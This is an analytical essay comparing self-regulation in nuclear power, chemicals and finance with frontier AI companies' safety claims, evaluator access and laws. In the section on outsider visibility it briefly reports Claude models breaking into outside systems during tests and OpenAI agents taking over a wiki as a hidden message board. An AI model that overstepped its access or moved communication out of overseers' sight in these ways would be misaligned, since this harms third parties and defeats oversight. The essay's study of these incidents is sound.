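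The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), which often criticizes the NRC, reviewed safety at American plants in 2010, the year of the 91 percent figure. It found that worker mistakes and problems with safety equipment were still raising the risk of damage to reactor cores.

Unplanned shutdowns are a more direct sign of trouble. A 1996 study that Taylor and Wolak cite found that they became less likely after Three Mile Island, especially at the plants with the worst records. We would expect this if INPO put pressure on those plants, though plants with unusually bad records also tend to improve without any help.

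American plants also went from 1979 to 2010 without another major accident, but that is weak evidence that self-regulation worked. If such accidents happened at random at a steady rate, 30 years without one would rule out only rates above about one every ten years, at 95 percent confidence.

INPO's own share of the improvement is even harder to establish. Every American company that runs a nuclear plant belongs to it, so there are no nonmembers for comparison. The capacity factor had also started from its low point several years before INPO existed, and a lot else changed afterwards:

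- Companies with several plants took over from companies with one. There were 45 plant operators in 1995 and 25 by the time of Taylor and Wolak's paper.
- Some states began to pay plant owners more if they produced more electricity.
- Many plants started to sell their power on open markets, where every extra hour of operation earned money.
- The NRC introduced a new system for overseeing plants in 2000 to correct weaknesses in the old one, according to the congressional auditor GAO.

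Even the industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, gives INPO only part of the credit. Its report *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) also lists a strong regulator and the companies' own safety culture. The Peach Bottom case and the executives' accounts of their annual meeting are better evidence than the national average that INPO affects behavior. INPO probably made plants safer, but nobody can say by how much.

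### Codes without results

Responsible Care was the chemical industry's attempt to repair its reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made the program a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output.

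The programme consisted of ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures companies should have, but not what the procedures should achieve. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

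Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it never did so. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association did not expel companies partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

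Companies could therefore easily adopt Responsible Care on paper, just as some adopted incentive plans they never used. In 1992 campaigners telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information. Li, Khanna and Vidovic explain in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014) that the reviews were not audits and did not identify legal violations. INPO's peer reviews, by contrast, end in a grade that a chief executive's rivals will see.

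### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions, and because many chemical companies never joined. Their data cover 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They worked as follows:

1. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it is, so that a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol.
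2. They predicted each plant's emissions from its branch of the industry and its number of employees.
3. They scored each plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction, and averaged the scores of each company's plants.
4. They compared how quickly members and nonmembers improved from year to year.

Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to join. So were large and well-known companies, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Heavy polluters may have joined to learn from cleaner companies, or to hide among them. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

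Once in the programme, members improved no faster than nonmembers. In the simplest comparison they improved more slowly, but this result is less certain. Members might have differed from other companies in ways the data do not record, so King and Lenox also used fixed effects, a method that removes lasting differences between companies by comparing each one with itself over time. The estimated disadvantage for members did not shrink, but it was no longer statistically significant. The margin of error was almost three times as wide because the method could use only the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996.

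In a second test, which used total emissions and included the years before the programme began, members did significantly worse than nonmembers even with fixed effects. After 1990, nonmembers' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 12 percentage points and members' by about one. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners may have turned their attention to companies outside the programme. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so an association that quoted only its members' progress could have made the programme look successful.

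Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to account more thoroughly for the fact that companies choose whether to join. A company joins as a whole, but pollution happens at particular plants. If Dow joins Responsible Care partly because it faces strict local rules in New Jersey, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for reasons that have little to do with conditions there. The two economists used such outside influences to estimate how membership itself affected a plant's pollution.

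An early draft of the study found no reduction in toxic air pollution per employee, and some versions of the analysis found an increase of 7 to 9 percent. The 2013 version estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year. The method assumes that what Dow learns at a plant in New Jersey does not help its plants in Louisiana, which may not be quite true. The size of the increase also varied with the version of the analysis, but none of this work found that membership made the average plant cleaner.

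### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital. They estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, or about 69 percent.

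| Plants | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Nonmembers, recorded | 1.12 |
| Members, recorded | 1.59 |
| Members, estimated with the programme | 1.32 |
| Members, estimated without the programme | 4.31 |

Members had more accidents than nonmembers. The 69 percent estimate instead compares members' accidents with the number they would have had if they had stayed out, which nobody can observe. The researchers estimated that number using differences in how air pollution law affected companies. Some companies mostly emitted chemicals that the government was already forcing them to cut, so Responsible Care's pollution code cost them little extra and they were more likely to join. The researchers argue that the law had no direct effect on accidents, because the required equipment cleans the air at the end of the process and does not prevent falls or explosions. If the same rules also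 led companies to modernize their plants, the estimate would overstate Responsible Care's effect.

The result is significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than researchers usually require, and the programme had no significant effect on fatal accidents. The result also implies that without the programme, members would have had almost four times as many accidents per plant as nonmembers did, which is hard to believe. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

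Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference between the accident and pollution results by how much a company gained from reducing each. An accident does about $26 million of damage to property alone, and fewer accidents also mean fewer lawsuits and cheaper insurance. Preventing accidents mostly takes managers' attention, and workers will help because they are the ones who get hurt. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals, so a company might get nothing in return. On this account, the programme prompted executives to do something already in their interest.

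The researchers did not test this explanation separately, but it fits their results better than the idea that Responsible Care was either sincere or a sham. It might also explain why the benefit seems to have faded. In a draft paper, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no safety advantage for members between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the programme helped mostly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. The second is what one would expect if working more safely was also profitable for companies outside the programme.

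### What outside certification changed

Critics had long complained that nobody outside the industry checked whether members followed the codes. The association responded by requiring members to get certified by an independent auditor from 2005. Members had to pass their first audit by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years.

This change seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants before and after 2005, using nonmembers to estimate what would have happened anyway. It found no discernible effect on average, although a 2013 draft had reported that certification reduced emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect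 on accidents either.

The accident result is weak evidence that certification did nothing, because serious accidents are rare. In the 2014 draft of that study, the members' plants had only 23 accidents between 2005 and 2010, so even a fairly large improvement would have been hard to detect. The emissions result is stronger evidence, because every plant in the data reports emissions each year.

One likely reason for the disappointing results is that the auditors certified only a company's management system. Such certification can at best close a policy-practice gap. It can leave a means-ends gap, because a company can have all the required procedures and still set itself easy targets.

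### Five conditions

The two programmes differ in five main conditions that might explain why INPO did better. Finance, which Taylor and Wolak compare with nuclear power, is a useful third case. Whether frontier AI companies meet these conditions is a separate question.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Finance before 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | One accident could close every plant | One accident damaged every company's reputation | Society needed the industry and would rescue it |
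| Visible failure | Peers inspected plants and chief executives saw the grades | Companies reported accidents and emissions by law, but graded their own progress on the codes | Some banks kept large risks off their balance sheets |
| Sanctions | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, loss of a manager's job | Expulsion, which the association never used | Regulators often did not use their powers |
| A regulator | Could close a plant, and sometimes had INPO's findings | Enforced the law but not the codes | Several, with overlapping duties |
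| Private benefit | Reliable plants earned more | Preventing accidents paid, but cutting pollution often did not | Taking risks paid |

King and Lenox emphasize sanctions most, and think "informed outsiders" should impose them. INPO's evaluators are well informed, but they aren't outsiders, because INPO belongs to the industry; the real outsider is the NRC. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for oil drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

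Self-regulation can also weaken the regulator it depends on. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that plants in Responsible Care got fewer planned government safety inspections than other plants, and possibly more lenient ones. Fewer inspections would be sensible if members were safer, but there is little evidence that they were for most of the programme's history. The NRC also leaves some of its work to INPO, and the two still cooperate closely. INPO wrote a section of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026. President Trump ordered reform of the NRC in May 2025. In *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), the Nuclear Energy Institute supports the order and asks for an approach that helps companies build plants. If the NRC became less willing to close a plant, we could see how much of INPO's authority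 depends on the threat of closure.

Private benefit may matter more than King and Lenox allowed. If the accident study's result is right, the programme worked for a while, even without sanctions, because members gained from complying. Sanctions seem to matter most where a company would lose money by keeping its promise.

Ellis adds that self-regulation worked in nuclear power partly because companies mostly served separate regions and used nearly identical technology, so they could tell each other about their mistakes without giving away customers or trade secrets. He reports that medicine, oil refining and oil exploration have all looked into copying INPO, but he thinks this is hard for them because they differ from nuclear power in these ways.

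Two industries and a comparison with finance are too few cases to show which of these conditions are necessary. Nuclear power had all of them, so its success does not show which ones it needed.

### Why banks did not watch each other

Before 2008 the big American banks and mortgage companies also depended on each other, and the failure of a few set off a crisis that hurt the rest. Yet they created nothing like INPO. Taylor and Wolak think the main reason is that society could not shut finance down. Electricity can come from coal or gas, so a government can give up nuclear power, as several in Europe decided to do after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Banks did not have to fear that a rival's recklessness would lead the public to abolish banking.

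Bankers also had more to gain from risk than nuclear companies did. State and federal authorities limited what most nuclear companies could charge, so those companies could not earn a fortune by cutting corners. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could expand quickly by guaranteeing loans that borrowers were unlikely to repay, and they protected themselves by finding jobs for politicians' friends and relatives. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York did not object when Citigroup built up hidden risks in 2006, although it had the power to do so.

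Taylor and Wolak nonetheless suggest studying whether finance could have its own version of INPO. Their explanation of why it lacks one is convincing, but the threat of closure alone cannot make an industry safe. Japan's nuclear companies faced the same threat before 2011, and it did not prevent the Fukushima accident.

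## Which conditions behind these cases hold for frontier AI companies

People who accuse a frontier AI company of safety-washing often cite oil or tobacco companies as precedents. Written out in premises, their argument is:

1. In older industries, companies put on a show of responsibility when outsiders could not judge how safe or clean they were, when breaking a promise cost little, and when the employees who knew better had little power.
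2. Frontier AI companies are in the same position.
3. So we should expect cosmetic responsibility from frontier AI companies too.

The first premise describes only a tendency. Many of the electric utilities that Kim and Lyon studied reported their emissions cuts fairly accurately, although the registry's rules were loose. So even if the second premise is true, it shows that safety-washing is likely in the industry, not that any particular company is doing it. The second premise is easier to check because there is a lot of evidence from 2025 and 2026.

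### How much outsiders can see

Much of what outsiders know about safety inside these companies comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' claims about them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the dangers of its models. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers never intended, from "very low" in its previous report to "low".

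In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If a model is safe mostly because it can't do much damage, its successors will be more dangerous unless the safeguards improve as fast as the models do.

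The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples, missing from the public version, that made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review and did neither.

METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, and it is also a safety reason if faster AI development is dangerous, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give it too. Still, METR was free to publish its main conclusions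 and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, so its readers, unlike viewers of Chevron's butterfly advertisements, know that they are not seeing everything.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

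The companies themselves can't see some of what is hidden from outsiders. Anthropic admitted in its August report that a filter against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how its Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, it noticed that the search had missed some, and in August it found a fourth incident. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

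Unlike the tobacco companies, which hid what they knew, Anthropic published facts that made it look careless, and preparing for an outside evaluator helped it find one of them. OpenAI may have been less forthcoming. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks, and that the company seems to have known this for many months before it became public.

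### Scoring the White House commitments

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For example, the commitment to research on societal risks became four indicators, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

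OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The six highest-scoring companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all scored at least 60 percent, so the overall average of 53 percent makes frontier companies look worse than they were.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run it. The average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of protection. Companies have a strong commercial reason to guard their weights, and explaining how they do it could make them less secure. Some of the companies that got zero hardly build models at all. The low average is therefore better evidence that companies disclose little about their security than that they neglect it.

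A high score is also limited evidence, because a company gets the point for testing its models even if the tests are poor. The scores can reveal a policy-practice gap but not a means-ends gap. They also don't show whether the companies would have done the same things without promising to. The commitments carried no penalties, and Wang and colleagues criticize the White House for creating no way to monitor them.

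### Safety frameworks that companies can rewrite

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. By late 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria based partly on practice in aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the paper accepts may be natural in such a young field. A more serious problem is that many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

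Companies can also change a clear commitment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The third version, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally. Anthropic explained that if one company paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

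Anthropic's argument may be right, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. The change resembles BP's retreat from renewable energy because the commitment depended on conditions that much of the public probably didn't know about. It also resembles HSBC's change because Anthropic announced it and gave its reasons, and a company that does this is not misleading anyone about its current policy.

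Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included the change in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, such as supporting a California AI law and filtering out requests that could help someone make a biological weapon. Such costs are better evidence of sincerity than a written policy. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did.

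The newest promises are no firmer than earlier ones. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

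### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job.

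Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator can still pass on something the company had not agreed to share. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the three disclosed and what OpenAI's agreement with METR allowed. The dispute over Margaret Mitchell's dismissal from Google poses a similar problem for outsiders.

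The effect on their colleagues doesn't depend on who is right. The three wrote that they feared the way OpenAI communicated the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. METR depends partly on what employees tell it, and employees who don't know exactly what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. California's AI law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act, but it does not mention private evaluators.

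This is one case at one company, and nobody has counted the safety researchers who criticized their employers and kept their jobs.

### Laws that punish broken promises

American companies that greenwashed in the 2000s had little to fear from the law. Frontier AI companies now have somewhat more.

| Law | What it requires | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
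| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar duties | $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, with a code of practice from 2025 | Developers must assess and reduce severe risks; following the code is one way to comply | 3 percent of worldwide turnover |

SB 53 comes close to a law against safety-washing. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days.

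The fines under the state laws are tiny for companies of this size. California's maximum fine is $1 million, while Calvin's list mentions deals by Anthropic for $500 billion worth of computing power. The EU's fines could hurt, but the European Commission has only been able to impose them since August 2026.

A law that holds companies to their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a large penalty similarly keeps trusted firms quiet. Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first company to write, alongside its main policy, a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules for models it uses only internally. Amodei defended this, too, as flexibility. If other companies do the same, regulators will enforce the weaker document while the public reads the more impressive main policy.

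### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, in October six METR staff got company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

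Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

METR's published reviews seem to weaken the worry about independence. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version (METR, 2026). METR's autumn reviews were also unflattering. INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspectorate, also had close ties to the companies it inspected and still seems to have improved safety.

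The objection about power is harder to answer. METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't fine it or delay a model. Even overseers with real power may not use it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York let Citigroup build up hidden risks, so banking is not a very encouraging precedent. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

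Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access, joining Anthropic in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might go out of control. METR published the study as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Participation was voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could have declined.

### What shareholders can sue over

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which exposed it to another kind of sanction. Under American securities law, investors can sue over a materially misleading statement in the offering documents without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. This gives lawyers a reason to put bad news in these documents. It may be why Anthropic announced in one of them that it had met its threshold, although METR's review had just raised the question and may also have prompted the announcement.

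Courts tend to dismiss investors' lawsuits over vague boasts, such as a company's statement that it takes safety seriously, because no reasonable investor would rely on such statements. Investors can recover only their own losses, and they usually sue after the share price has fallen. A company could therefore endanger the public for years without giving its shareholders grounds to sue.

### Whether AI has what made INPO work

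In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew eight lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power, and concluded that voluntary programmes can play an important part in making AI safer. They addressed two of their seven recommendations to national regulators, so they did not expect the industry to manage alone. But they chose two industries in which such programmes had helped, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care would have been a less encouraging example.

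Frontier AI meets INPO's five conditions only in part.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | One accident could close every plant | Untested |
| Visible failure | Peers inspect plants and chief executives see the grades | Companies share some information, but nobody grades them all |
| Sanctions | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, loss of a manager's job | Embarrassment, fines and lawsuits |
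| A regulator | Can close a plant | The EU can order a model off its market; no American regulator has a similar power |
| Private benefit | Reliable plants earn more | Reliable models sell better, but delaying a launch costs money |

It is unclear whether one company's disaster would stop the others. The break-ins and the hijacked wiki did not stop them, but those were minor compared with Three Mile Island. After a catastrophe, a government might well halt AI development, or it might decide that halting was too risky while foreign companies carried on. In the second case, AI would be more like banking, which society would not shut down. A rival might even gain customers from a competitor's accident. Researchers could test this by studying share prices after AI incidents, as Barnett and King did for chemical accidents.

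The closest thing to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the six companies that did best on the White House commitments. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and dangerous abilities. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), this sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", though it gives no examples. The agreement is voluntary and deliberately narrow, and the Forum does not describe any inspections or grades.

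Grades would be harder to introduce in AI than in nuclear power, because AI companies compete directly with each other. Anthropic made its redactions to keep rivals from learning how to speed up their research, which suggests that AI companies can share little without helping their competitors. An outside body such as METR could inspect all the companies without passing on their secrets, but it would need their permission.

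Insurers and rivals have much less power over a frontier AI company than over the owner of a nuclear plant. No American law makes AI companies insure against a catastrophe or share the cost of one, so a company could keep operating even if an insurer thought it reckless and refused to cover it. Rivals could expel a company from the Forum, but it would lose little except the information members share.

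The last condition, private benefit, may have mattered most in Responsible Care. AI companies have their own reasons to fix a model that deletes customers' files, because the customers will notice and leave. They have less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt people who aren't their customers.

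## Where the comparison with frontier AI breaks down

Frontier AI companies face some of the same conditions that led older industries to put on a show of responsibility. But they differ from oil companies, cigarette makers and airport authorities in at least six ways that could make the precedents misleading. Some of these differences favor the companies, while others make empty safety claims more dangerous than empty environmental claims.

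### No agreed unit of danger

A researcher who doubts an electric utility's claims can look up how much fuel it burned, and epidemiologists can count smokers' deaths. Nobody has a comparable figure for the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, so nobody can calculate the gap between what a developer says about safety and how it performs. METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models was low, but another careful reader of the same evidence might disagree.

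A clean record is weak evidence that an AI company is safe. Suppose one company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 1 in 10 chance. After three years, the first has a 99.7 percent chance of a clean record and the second a 73 percent chance. Both would probably have clean records, even though the second is a hundred times as dangerous.

Airports have the same problem because attacks on airliners are rare, and auditors partly got around it by testing the checkpoints directly. Outsiders could measure how often an AI company's monitoring catches a planted attempt at sabotage, or how long a broken filter goes unnoticed. These figures wouldn't give the probability of a catastrophe, but the company would find it hard to explain away bad results.

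Other counts are less informative. Anthropic recently delayed training its next model and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The number could reflect a thorough search or poor security, and nobody knows how many issues remain.

Safety claims about frontier AI are much harder to measure than environmental claims, though environmental claims can be hard to measure too, as the dispute over rainforest credits showed.

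### When failure and pretense look alike

An oil company that wants to cut its emissions knows roughly what to do, which is to produce less oil. If it spends its money on new wells instead, critics can reasonably conclude that it isn't trying. But nobody yet knows what would make a very capable AI safe. A company that tries hard and fails may end up with a similar safety team, similar published tests and as dangerous a model as a company that only pretended to try.

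The accusation of safety-washing is easy to misuse against people who simply prefer another approach to safety. One company might spend its safety budget on stopping chatbots from insulting people, and another on detecting models that deceive their developers. Each could accuse the other of safety-washing even if both were sincere.

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, disagrees that the right course is unknown. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he argues that nuclear power and aviation already have proven methods for making software-based systems safer. These methods cover dangers in the software itself and in how it interacts with people and other machines. They might have caught the misconfiguration behind Claude's break-ins. But keeping a test offline is much easier than controlling a model more capable than its overseers. Dobbe dismissed that control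 problem as science fiction and considers frontier models "unsafe-by-design", so he offers no way to build a safe one.

His comparison with the Peanut Corporation of America is more useful. When tests found salmonella in the company's peanuts, its chief executive, Stewart Parnell, ordered staff to retest them until they got a negative result. Nine people died, and a court sentenced Parnell to 28 years in prison. Not knowing how to make AI safe can excuse an AI company's disappointing test results, but the company can still know that it shouldn't hide them by repeating a failed test until the model passes.

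Security theater is a better comparison than greenwashing for honest failures because it doesn't require deceit. A safety team may sincerely believe in tests that would not catch a dangerous model.

### Companies that warn about their own product

Cigarette makers told the public that their products were "not injurious to health", whereas the heads of AI companies warn that people could lose control of theirs and ask governments for rules. On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside AI companies. He also wants the government to be able to block the training or release of a model, and wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo the same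 day calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence and for requiring companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

In the 1960s, the US Surgeon General warned about smoking and tobacco companies denied the danger. With AI, government and industry have almost exchanged those roles. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

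Frontier AI companies do differ from tobacco companies, but they differ much less from BP. BP's chief executive publicly accepted in 1997 that climate change called for action, three years before the company adopted its sunburst logo. An AI company can likewise be right that AI is dangerous and still exaggerate how careful it is. Green advertising works mainly on people who think the environment is in trouble, and a reputation for care similarly becomes more valuable to an AI company as people become more afraid of AI.

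Warnings may also serve a commercial purpose. A technology that could escape human control sounds powerful, which might attract investors. In October, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's share offering (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argues that safety rules impose fixed costs that startups, unlike large companies, can't absorb.

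These explanations lead to different predictions, though a chief executive could have all three motives at once.

| Main motive | What we would expect | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the technology | Costly precautions before any law requires them | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but went public on schedule |
| Advertising | Warnings that stop when they become a liability | Politicians lost patience with AI leaders, who kept warning |
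| Keeping out rivals | Rules that burden small companies most | Anthropic's June proposal covered only large companies; Sacks says a later bill would reach startups |

The evidence that frontier AI companies are afraid is mixed. Anthropic will wait only 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends, though he says the company may lengthen its wait. A worried company might choose a short wait to keep less careful rivals from getting ahead, but a company might also choose one to get credit for caution without much delay. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. That would be a demanding test of sincerity, and a company that was afraid could still fail it.

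Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei means what he says but puts his commercial ambitions first. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public."

Advertising alone does not explain the warnings very well. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October, lawmakers and White House officials regarded AI leaders as a growing political liability. A company that only wanted publicity might have stopped giving the warnings. But a company may be willing to annoy politicians if the warnings impress investors, so this evidence isn't strong.

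Whether the charge of keeping out rivals holds depends on the details of the rules. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June proposal applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Those financial thresholds would exempt most startups. In October, Sacks objected that a new bill written by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A fixed computation threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, but small companies would still be exempt if the bill kept the financial thresholds.

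Rules can also favor Anthropic without affecting startups. Karpf points out that Amodei wants the whole industry to adopt testing and audits that Anthropic already has. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, proposes that Congress require regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. The proposal to let the government block training is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would probably affect the leading company first, and Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning the race.

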